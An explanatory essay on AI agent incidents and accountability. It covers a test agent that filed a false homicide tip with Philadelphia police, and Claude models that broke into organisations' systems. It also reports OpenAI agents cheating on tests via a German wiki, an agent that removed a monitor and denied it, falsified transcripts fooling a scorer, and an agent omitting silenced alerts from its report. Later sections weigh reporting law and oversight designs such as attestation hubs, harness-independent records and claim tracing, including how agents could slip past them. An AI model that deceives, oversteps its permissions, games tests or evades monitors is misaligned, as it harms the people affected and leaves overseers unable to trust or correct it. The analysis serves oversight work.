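In an automated test, Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page came from PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about unsolved killings. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the agent filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and the agent left the optional name and contact fields blank.

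The agent's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. They "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, writes in PhillyVoice that a human worker with the same list would still know not to send the police a made-up eyewitness account. She would rather tell agents what they may do than what they may not.

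The tip was a false self-report, since the agent presented itself as a person who had been near the scene. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, because the agent gained nothing from the false claim. Even without any intent to mislead, the tip could have led a detective to spend a day looking for the person it described.

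In Pennsylvania, it is a misdemeanour for people to pretend to give the police information about an offence when they know they have none. A human who submitted the same tip could have been charged. But the offence depends on what a person knew, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip until late September.

### Seventy-two days in the records

A spam filter caught the tip before it reached the unit that vets such information, and officials have not explained why. The filter kept police from wasting time on the tip, but it did not alert anyone that an AI had written it.

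Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts in July, after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on the 21st. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the first results and describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed the access.

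The review then widened to tests in which models were supposed to have internet access. Reviewers looked for serious incidents before milder ones, according to the company's account in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). That order was sensible, but it probably left the tip until near the end. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it, and stopped the test.

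The police received notice on 7 October, nine days after the discovery. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that date from a police statement, while PhillyVoice gives 8 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the police and Anthropic met the day after the notice, which probably explains the discrepancy. On 9 October, the police made the incident public shortly before Anthropic published its own report.

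Reading the transcript was enough to establish what had happened because the agent had not hidden anything. Training agents to admit misconduct, as Li and colleagues tried to do, would probably not have helped, since an agent that thinks it has completed an example task sees no misconduct to admit. A list of every form the agent had submitted would have been more useful.

The same report also covered 20 visa applications, none of which the State Department had processed. A department official said that a Claude model had submitted 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026, according to PJ Media. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing The New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. If the official's dates are right, the department heard about most of the applications some 14 months late.

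In another test, a researcher told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An agent that makes this mistake may honestly but wrongly report that it stopped in time.

### OpenAI and the German wiki

OpenAI's agents used wikis, websites that anyone can edit, as improvised message boards. The company acknowledged this only after Reuters reported that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to cheat on tests. According to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*, OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The company did not immediately explain why it had waited.

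OpenAI wrote in its statement that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment found in training, testing or use. It was right about the lack of a standard, but a company doesn't need one to tell the people who run a wiki that its software has been writing on it.

In both cases, the developer knew before the public did, and no agent told an outsider. Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the tip, while OpenAI spoke about the wiki after a news agency had. OpenAI may still have been investigating, and a few weeks of silence does not prove it meant to stay silent. But the public cannot tell a slow investigation from a decision to say nothing, which is one reason for legal reporting deadlines.

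### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants.

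| Law | What a company must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| California SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours |
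| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | At most 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 in some other grave cases |

A voluntary EU code of practice sets more precise deadlines for general-purpose models, from two to 15 days. The duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027.

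Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, and it is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might find an incident that the company missed or kept quiet by sampling transcripts, but would not find it just by checking that the company has a written safety policy.

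### When a model's deception counts

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, either after unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or after loss of control of the model. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

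The remaining kind is deception by a model, but only when the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must also happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The false police tip does not come close to triggering the duty to report. The agent misled the police, not Anthropic, and was not trying to evade monitoring. Nobody was hurt. Haiku 4.5 may also not count as a frontier model, in which case California only encourages a report.

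Most of the false reports described in earlier sections would not count either. An agent that claims to have read 240 proofs after opening one deceives its user but leaves the developer's controls intact. OpenAI's Astra comes closer, because it removed a monitor and denied doing so when asked. But OpenAI could still argue that removing one monitor from one programmer's code did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

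The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. It killed nobody and its known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. Agents had falsified transcripts to fool a scorer, in a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. A regulator could argue that the falsification increased catastrophic risk because the agents were also attacking a real company. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to pass a test, not to escape its monitoring.

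New York's act uses the same category of critical safety incident, so the tip very probably would not count there either. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. It does not list deception of a developer in its own right. A false tip caught by a spam filter would not qualify, even if the agent had sent it to police in the EU.

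A different EU rule might have helped the police in Lyon. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, a provider must design a system that interacts directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. It is unclear whether an agent interacts directly with a detective who reads its tip the next morning. If it does, the tip should have carried a label, and the police could have discarded it on the first day without waiting for an incident report.

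If the tip had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have run from discovery on 28 September to 13 October, and Anthropic's notice on 7 October would have met it. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 1 October, six days before the notice. Because both deadlines run from discovery, neither counts the previous 72 days, which made up most of the delay.

SB 53 would not necessarily have helped Philadelphia anyway. Unless there is imminent danger, the report goes to California's emergency office, not to the victim. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office's annual summary will be anonymised.

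The federal government has started to demand more than the states do. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* describes as voluntary. On 9 October, after hearing from Anthropic, the new Super Intelligence Force announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents, notify those affected and repair the harm. The Force called this "not optional" but specified no penalties. It has 120 days from 4 October to recommend how to oversee AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, has cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting.

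### When it pays to report

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the economics of self-reporting long before AI agents existed. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider someone who may commit a harmful act and an authority that inspects people at random. Let p be the chance of an inspection, which always reveals the act, and s the fine for anyone it catches. Someone who reports the act first pays a different fine, r, and avoids the inspection. A person who cares only about the expected cost will report if

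r ≤ p × s

When the two sides are equal, reporting and silence cost the same, and the model assumes that people report.

Suppose the penalty for a concealed incident that is discovered, s, is $1 million and the chance of detection, p, is 0.2. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $200,000, so a company would report if the fine for reporting were $150,000 but not if it were $250,000. If the chance of detection fell to 0.05, the expected cost of silence would fall to $50,000, and the company would not report even if the fine were $150,000.

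Kaplow and Shavell show that it is best to set r equal to p × s. A lower r would still produce reports, but the authority would pay for more inspections than necessary. When r equals p × s, companies have as much reason to avoid the harmful act as they would without self-reporting, and the authority saves money because it need not inspect those who have confessed.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have had an incident and each inspection costs $10,000. Without self-reporting, the authority inspects 200 companies for $2 million. With r at $200,000, the 100 companies report and the authority inspects a fifth of the other 900 for $1.8 million. The companies with incidents each pay a certain $200,000 instead of facing a one-in-five chance of paying $1 million.

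The model also applies when a company controls only its precautions and harm occurs by chance, which suits AI testing better. One of the paper's examples is a firm that tries to prevent pollutant leaks and reports the ones that happen.

AI developers differ from that firm in one important way, because they may not know that anything has happened. Anthropic had to search its records to find the tip. Let q be the chance that a search turns up an incident and k the cost of searching. If the law fines a company for an unreported incident whether or not it knew, searching pays only when

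q × (p × s − r) > k

If q is 0.1 and r is $100,000, the left side is $10,000, so a search that costs more than that is not worth it. If r is $200,000, the best level in the original model, the left side is zero and no company would pay to search.

The incentive is worse if the duty to report begins when a company discovers an incident, as it does in California, because the company can then avoid reporting by not looking for incidents. SB 53 partly offsets this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a plan for identifying critical safety incidents. How much that helps depends on whether anyone checks that developers follow their plans.

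### Why fines move a company and not its agent

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and a developer can change its tests, hire reviewers or write to the police to avoid the fine. Haiku 4.5 has no money, so r and s are both zero for the agent and the inequality holds only as a tie. The convention that a tie leads to a report is an assumption about people, and there is no reason to extend it to agents.

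A developer can build a similar inequality into training. Suppose a model loses one point for a breach it admits and ten points for a hidden breach that the grader finds. Admitting a breach is the better policy if the grader finds more than one in ten hidden breaches. Such training might make later versions of the model more forthcoming, but the developer chooses the scores. In either case, the law would act on the developer.

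For a large AI company, a fine of $1 million is small compared with the damage to its reputation. The same reasoning applies if r and s include bad publicity. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $2 million in lost business, while being caught hiding it would cost $15 million on top of the $1 million fine. If the chance of detection is 20%, silence costs $3.2 million on average, so the company reports. At 10%, the average cost falls to $1.6 million and the company stays silent. The decision depends mainly on the chance of detection and hardly at all on the fine.

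### Who else could have found out

The chance that outsiders would trace the Philadelphia tip looked tiny. The message carried no name, the spam filter had removed it, and two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed the break-ins, which were far more serious. If the chance was 1%, the expected fine for not reporting the tip would have been $10,000, even under a law that covered it.

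Anthropic reported it anyway, so the fines in the model cannot explain its decision. Its employees knew about the tip and could have leaked it. The company had also been publishing other incidents since July and was about to brief the White House. Or it may have thought the police ought to know. One disclosure is not enough to tell which of these motives mattered, or what a company with less public attention on it would do.

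The wiki case fits the model more closely, since OpenAI acknowledged the agents' behaviour only after outsiders had found it. Independent researchers can play the same role as reporters. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce detected a primitive, failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents that were probably OpenAI's. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites, via Reuters, an expert on AI systems who suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed.

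Some measures would directly raise the chance of detection. SB 53 sets up a channel through which the public can report critical incidents, and the state can pass on reports from a developer's own employees. Illinois's audits may help from 2028. Signed web requests like those ChatGPT's agent sends would have helped most in Philadelphia. If the police website had checked signatures, the police could have traced the form to Anthropic the same night.

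### Speed and candour

Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Joe Gabriel Simonson, director of public affairs at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote that companies must disclose incidents immediately. Anthropic stressed that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than its earlier break-ins. In a statement quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the Force described the same incidents as "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems.

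The police complaint involved two delays that need different remedies. Better monitoring could shorten the 72 days before discovery. Anthropic has since moved some tests offline and built tools that automatically detect and block such behaviour, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. A notification deadline would affect only the nine days after discovery.

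Nine days is not long to work out why a model invented a witness, but the police only needed one sentence telling them to ignore a particular tip. California's reporting form shows that a first notice can be short. The developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use, and may file an amended report later. A 72-hour deadline for such a notice seems reasonable.

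Developers might become less candid if every disclosure brings punishment. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The investigators from METR and Redwood had a similar worry about their own report. Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with the companies, but he also holds them responsible whenever their products hack someone.

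Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests that the worry is partly right. A heavier penalty for an incident that a company reports, r, discourages reporting, but a heavier penalty for silence, s, encourages it. The Force has threatened not to tolerate late reports, inadequate repairs or a lack of accountability, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. This threat could encourage or discourage reporting unless the Force treats companies that report promptly more leniently than those that others expose.

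Keeping reports confidential, as California does, also makes it less risky to be candid, but it can leave victims uninformed. Telling the victim directly would be a better rule for small incidents. Lior calculates that if agents carry out a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 goes wrong, there will be 100 mistakes daily. No state office could investigate all of them, and most would matter only to the person or organisation affected.

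Leniency for reported incidents gives companies less reason to prevent them. Better detection would reduce this problem, because a state could fine reported incidents more heavily and companies would still do better to report. If the fine for hiding an incident were $1 million and the chance of discovery rose from 20% to 50%, the state could charge up to $500,000 for a reported incident, instead of $200,000.

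## Approving actions on outside evidence instead of the agent's word

Incident reports, fines and audits come after an agent has acted. Police can ignore a false tip once they learn it is false, but nobody can take back a drug that a patient has swallowed. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes blocking irreversible actions unless parties other than the agent confirm that the conditions for them are met.

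The idea comes from human institutions. American doctors can reason about a patient however they like, but before they prescribe a controlled drug, they need a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration. A separate authority vouches for each of these. Salfeld-Nebgen calls this pattern institutional attestation and applies it to AI agents, which can plan freely but need outside evidence before taking their riskiest actions.

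### The agent as courier

Under this model, the agent cannot carry out high-risk actions itself and must go through a program called the hub. To release new software to a company's customers, for example, the agent declares its intent to the hub, which returns a random identifier for the request and a list of the evidence it requires.

The agent then contacts the services that hold the evidence. The testing system reports whether the software passed its tests, the code-review system reports how many people approved it, and a security scanner lists the weaknesses it found. Each service signs its answer with a secret key that the agent does not have. The signature also covers the request identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot alter an answer, reuse it for another request or use it after it expires.

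When the agent submits these attestations, the hub rejects the request if any is missing, expired, wrongly signed or tied to another request. Otherwise it applies a fixed rule. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, two people must have approved it, no review comments can be open, and the scanner must have found no serious weaknesses. If the facts satisfy the rule, the hub releases the software or gives the agent a narrow permission to release it, and otherwise it refuses.

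The hub stores each decision with its evidence in a log that exposes later edits. An auditor can check the signatures, apply the same rule to the same facts and see whether the result matches, without asking the agent anything. An approved action also produces a signed receipt, which a later action can require. For example, a prescription for a patient who has transferred from another clinic can require a receipt showing that their medical records were released.

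Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept, the Zero-Trust Action Hub, that illustrates how the parts fit together. The paper reports no measurements, so it does not show how long approvals take, how often attesters make mistakes or how well the hub withstands an attack.

The software example also has a gap, because the testing system signs the test result and the request identifier but not a fingerprint of the software it tested. Unless the identifier is tied to one version, an agent could have one version tested and release another. Zhao avoids this problem in the email case by requiring each approval to specify the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and attestations need to be equally specific.

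### Deleting the customer list

In the customer list example from the first section, suppose the firm classifies deleting `customers.csv` and its copies as high-risk. The agent can propose the deletion and give its reasons, but other parties have to supply the facts used to decide whether to approve it.

| Fact | Who supplies it | What the record shows if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which files to delete, and why | The agent | What the agent asked for |
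| Where copies exist | The storage and backup systems | Which system failed to list a copy |
| Whether the firm must keep the list for a court case | The legal department's register | What the register contained, and when |
| Whether a manager agreed | The server that issues permissions | Who approved the deletion of which files |
| Whether the copies are gone | The storage and backup systems, after the deletion | Which copies remained |

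If the agent asks to delete two files and the inventories list three, the hub refuses. The agent adds the backup copy, a manager approves all three files, and the hub deletes them. The operator can then check the deletion against the new inventories instead of relying on the agent's report. The same check would have exposed Ash's false assurance in the university lab, because the confirmation would have had to come from Proton's servers.

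The firm can still get a wrong answer. If an employee has a fourth copy of the list on a laptop that neither inventory covers, every attestation will be valid even though the list still exists. But the record will show which systems the firm chose to check, so someone can ask the person who chose them, and neither the agent nor the manager would be the obvious one to blame.

Another weakness is that an attestation can become outdated before the hub acts on it. Suppose the legal register confirms at 10:00 that the firm can delete the list, and the attestation is valid for ten minutes. A lawyer enters a court order to keep the list at 10:04, and the hub deletes it at 10:06. The firm has then destroyed evidence even though the hub followed its rule. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests shorter expiry times or a fresh check just before the action. The firm could also lock the files away for a week before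 erasing them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a similar waiting period for purchases, during which people can still intervene.

### A record from a second writer

The hub's log covers only the actions that pass through it. For other actions, a reviewer usually depends on the harness, the program that runs the agent's commands. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record.

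They then made one harness falsify its record in 28 runs. In half of them it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it invented a sentence. The harness protected its record with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. The chain passed verification all 28 times because, like a signature, it reveals only changes made after an entry is written.

Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. A widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one similar fault left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, with no sign that anything was missing.

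Dai and colleagues' remedy is to keep a second record, outside the harness, of everything that passes between the harness and the model. A program compares this with the harness's own record. In a test with rules fixed in advance, it flagged 64 of 66 altered records and none of 84 unaltered ones. People who had only the harness's record did much worse on a different set. Majority votes among three readers identified 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

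A second record is especially important for proving that something never happened. In Zhao's email case, one exception was enough to disprove the firm's claim, but supporting the claim would require a record that would reveal any exception. Likewise, the firm can use the hub's log to show that it approved the deletions that went through the hub. To show that there were no others, it would have to compare the log with the storage system's own list of deletions.

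### Checking rules and tracing claims

An action can meet every factual condition and still be something the operator does not want. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, which is meant to address this problem. Before each action, AgentBound checks the permissions the operator has given the agent, a signed set of rules for the agent's behavior, and the website or service's description of what the action does there. Each check can permit the action, send it for review or deny it, and AgentBound applies the strictest result.

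For example, an agent might have permission to issue refunds of up to $500, while the operator's rules require a manager to review anything above $200. A $300 refund would then need the manager's approval. A $600 refund would be denied even if the manager approved it, because a review cannot override a denial.

Each decision produces a receipt that identifies the exact versions of the permissions, rules and service description that applied. The agent and AgentBound both sign it, and an auditor can repeat the decision later. The receipt holds the operator to account as well as the agent, because an operator who set a lax rule could not later claim that a stricter one was in force.

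AgentBound also reloads the rules at the start of each work cycle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a buyer who mistakenly authorised an agent to spend $20,000, then corrected the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent had checked its limit only at the beginning, so it closed the deal above $10,000. If the limit had been part of the operator's rules, AgentBound would have applied the correction at the next cycle, provided that cycle began before the deal closed.

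Rules that AgentBound reads directly from the operator also cannot weaken as one agent passes them to another. OpenAI's Astra loosened a ban on disabling a monitor in this way. But Astra removed the monitor by editing code, and AgentBound would have had to recognise that edit as disabling a monitor. Some rules may also depend on self-reports. If an operator requires review whenever an agent's confidence is low, an agent that supplies its own confidence figure can avoid review by reporting high confidence. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet published results.

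LEDGER, a review tool (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), checks what an agent writes in its final report, which neither AgentBound nor the hub does. It links each claim to the actions, files and tests behind it. It works from the records of an ordinary session, so the agent does not have to describe its own work. A reviewer starts with a claim such as "the tests pass" and follows the links back to the original commands and their results.

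In one trial, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The first version passed the tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points in a network, added a safeguard and ran another test. Its final report mentioned one passing run, but LEDGER showed which test covered the main function and which covered the safeguard. If an agent claimed to have read 240 proofs but the links led to only one, the claim would be even easier to check.

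Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions and do not measure how often its links are wrong. They treat the links as an aid to review and keep the original records visible, because a language model decides which records belong together and which support a claim.

These designs complement one another because they deal with different failures.

| Design | Gap it mainly closes | When it works | What a reviewer still has to trust |
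|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation hub | Unauthorised act, where a required fact does not hold | Before the action | The attesters |
| AgentBound | Unauthorised act, where the operator's rules forbid it | Before the action | The description of the action |
| Second record outside the harness | Missing or altered record | After the action | The second writer |
| LEDGER | False claim in a report | After the action | The transcript and the model that links it |

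### What an account can add

Cranefield and Oren instead want agents to take part in accountability themselves, by explaining their conduct, answering questions and demanding explanations from other agents. They are interested in open systems, where agents from different organisations meet without an agreed procedure. An attestation hub is hard to set up there, because somebody has to write the rules and decide whose signatures count.

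They illustrate this with a fictional earthquake. A robot carrying medical supplies gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle that is not on its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and the injured people get much worse. A human operator asks the robot why it did not request a new map. It answers that its rules allow this only if the current map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour.

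A hub would not have found this fault. The robot had permission for its mission and followed the rule about maps, so it would have passed every check. A log could have recorded the age of the map, but a reviewer would have had to guess that it mattered. The operator found a bad rule by asking why the robot rejected an alternative. An account can also include mitigating circumstances, such as the rescue that blocked the first route, and the operator can ask what the robot would have done under a different rule.

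The full transcript can't replace the agent's account, because a person rarely has the time or knowledge to analyse it. Cranefield and Oren want the agent to select what is relevant and the questioner to ask for more. But an agent that selects can also leave things out. The OpenAI agent that reported sending no Slack messages gave a short, relevant and true account, but omitted the safety alerts it had silenced. The questioner therefore needs access to the transcript as well.

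The robots in the story also follow explicit rules that they can quote, whereas a language model may invent a plausible reason after it acts. The questions are still useful, because the operator could have checked the age of the map, the rule and the blocked route without trusting the robot. An agent's account is most useful for finding evidence and improving rules. It should not be enough to unlock an irreversible action, since an agent may give a persuasive reason for a bad plan.

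People also have to answer for the rules they change. Later in the story, the operator orders more frequent mapping and postpones the drones' maintenance to make time for it. Several drones stop working, and a supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician. Cranefield and Oren warn that each inquiry can add another layer of bureaucracy, and they list choosing proportionate remedies as an open research problem.

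### When the evidence is wrong or the action is not on the list

A signature proves who made a statement but doesn't show that the statement is true. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that a dishonest attester or a stolen key would defeat the check that depends on it. Adding attesters does not necessarily help, because each usually vouches for a different fact. Suppose the legal register wrongly clears 1% of the files that the firm has to keep. The inventories and the manager's approval would not catch those errors. A second legal check with the same error rate would reduce the combined rate to 0.01% if its errors were independent of the first's, but the rate would stay at 1% if both checks read the same faulty database.

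The hub also protects only against actions that somebody has classified as high-risk. Before an agent sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness statement, few organisations would have classified filling in a web form that way. Small, reversible harms are especially likely to be left out, though they can add up when agents work quickly. An agent can also divide a harmful plan into permitted steps, such as exporting a customer database 50 names at a time. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges this and recommends human review of unusual patterns.

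A hub can control an agent's actions only if the agent has no other way to act. Ash could run any command on its machine, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found login credentials online. A hub would not have stopped Ash or those agents if they could reach the same systems directly. The operator has to remove the agent's own access, and the systems have to reject requests that do not come through the hub.

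### The cost in time and privacy

Signing evidence takes very little computing time. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a system in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28 milliseconds, not counting the time needed to send the receipt to a public log.

Waiting for people takes far longer. If a firm makes 200 deletions a day and two managers each spend five minutes on every one, they will need more than 33 hours in total. They would probably start approving requests without reading them. Zhao's email policy lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once, which saves time and still specifies what the approval covers. But the record still cannot show whether the person understood what they approved. Salfeld-Nebgen therefore considers the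 model suitable for high-stakes actions but not for large volumes of routine ones.

Detailed evidence can also expose the people it concerns. Figuera encrypts each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, but the public log still shows which service signed it and which receipts belong to the same authorisation. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) stores fingerprints of an agent's requests instead of their content. This works well for a long document but less well for a customer's email address, because anyone who guesses the address may be able to compute its fingerprint and check for a match. The log could therefore let others reconstruct a customer list that a firm has deleted.

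### Actions that cross organisations

Suppose the firm has also sent the customer list to a mailing company, and the firm's agent asks the mailing company's agent to delete it. If a copy turns up later, the firm's log may show a request to delete everything, while the mailing company's log shows a request to delete one file. To settle the dispute, someone has to match the two entries and find out what each agent passed on.

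*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording which agent made the request, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome at every handover. A shared identifier for the whole job would let an investigator link the entries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that each organisation should sign its own part. The signature would make it hard for the mailing company to change its story later, though it would not prove that the company deleted the list.

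Many organisations are not ready for this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. The paper infers that this kind of accountability is missing in about three quarters of deployments, if the survey is representative. That estimate is too high, because the 28% excludes organisations that can trace actions in nine of their ten environments. Even so, a dispute may arise in the one environment where such an organisation can't trace them.

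*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the task of keeping records coherent to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents. This works if the firm and the mailing company use the same platform, but there may be no such operator if their agents contact each other directly over the internet.

Figuera's receipts do not need one, because the mailing company's system would sign a receipt for the request and publish it in encrypted form. But the receipt would not reveal a copy the company quietly kept, and the public log might fail to return every receipt. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. Services also have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

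A customer can create a reason to provide evidence by refusing to pay without it. The firm's contract could make the last payment depend on a signed inventory from the mailing company's storage provider, as well as a receipt from the company itself. The contract needs to name this evidence because a payment system may receive only what the parties submit. In *RAILS* (2026), a design for settling transactions between agents, the system receives only the evidence that the party doing the work and any third parties choose to provide, not the full transcript. If the contract did not name the storage provider, the mailing company could submit only its own agent's report that it had deleted the list.
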